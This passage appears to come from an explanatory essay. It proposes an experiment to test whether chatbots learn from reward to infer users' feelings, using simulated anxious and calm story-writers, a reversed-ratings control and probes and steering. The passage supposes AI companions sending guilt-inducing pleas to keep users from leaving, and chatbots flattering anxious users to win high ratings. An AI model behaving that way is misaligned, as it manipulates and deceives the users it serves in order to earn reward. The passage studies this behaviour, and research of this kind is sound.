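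Even if an AI companion had learned from reward to plead with users not to leave, it might not be inferring their feelings. Users say goodbye explicitly, and a guilt-inducing reply could work on enough of them to be worth sending to everyone. To find evidence of inference, researchers would have to check whether the pleas change with the user's mood, for example whether the companion tells lonely users it will miss them but asks bored users an intriguing question.

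### An experiment to tell flattery from inference

Williams and colleagues' method could be adapted to test for feelings instead of gullibility. Suppose simulated users ask a chatbot for comments on their short stories. Half are anxious and rate praise highly, and half are calm and rate criticism highly. During training, the anxious users always mention that they have been sleeping badly, and the calm users never do.

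The researchers would then test the chatbot on two new kinds of user. Some are anxious but don't mention sleep. Instead, they apologise for the story and ask whether they should delete it. Others are calm but have slept badly because of noisy neighbours.

| What the chatbot has learned | Anxious, no mention of sleep | Calm, slept badly |
|---|---|---|
| Praise everyone | Praise | Praise |
| Praise people who mention bad sleep | Criticism | Praise |
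| Praise anxious people | Praise | Criticism |

If the chatbot praised only the anxious users, that would be evidence that it infers users' feelings and uses them, but not that it learned to do so from reward. It may have already learned from human writing to be gentle with anxious people, as the warm models apparently did with sad ones. To test this, the researchers could train a second copy with the ratings reversed, so that anxious users give high ratings to criticism and calm users give them to praise. If the second copy learned to criticise anxious users and praise calm ones, and did so with new users too, reward would have to be the cause, because people are usually gentler with anxious people.

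Probes and steering could then show whether the chatbot relied on a representation of anxiety. If it did, removing that representation while the chatbot read a message should make it treat anxious and calm users alike, while removing a random pattern of the same size should change little.

The final step would be to repeat the test with volunteers who privately report how anxious they are, because a chatbot that succeeds with simulated users may have learned only how a language model writes when it imitates an anxious person.
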